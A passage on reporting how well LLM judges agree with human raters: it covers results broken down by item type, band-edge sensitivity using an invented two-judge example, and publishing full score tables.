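It also helps to report results separately for different kinds of item. The judge in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* had a rank correlation with people of 0.58 on image generation, 0.17 on outreach messages and 0.16 on inventing acronyms. The average of 0.30 doesn't describe any of the three. In *BenGER*, the main judge passed a test of whether it could replace a human reviewer on solutions written by people, but failed it on solutions written by language models, which are what the benchmark exists to grade. (The test had only five reviewers, so the contrast may partly be luck.)

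Finally, an evaluator can move each edge by a point and report how much band accuracy changes. In the invented example, moving both edges by one point in either direction raises Judge A from 60% to 100% and lowers Judge B from 100% to 80%, so a reader would have reason not to choose between them on band accuracy alone. If the bands correspond to real decisions, the original edges still matter most, but a large change shows that many items have scores close to those edges.

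The most complete option is to publish a table showing how often each pair of judge and reference scores occurs. On a ten-point scale, the table has 100 cells. Readers can use it to calculate band accuracy for any band edges, mean absolute error, mean difference, rank correlation and any version of kappa. With a second table for two human annotators, they could also compare the judge's agreement with the reference to the agreement between humans on the same bands.
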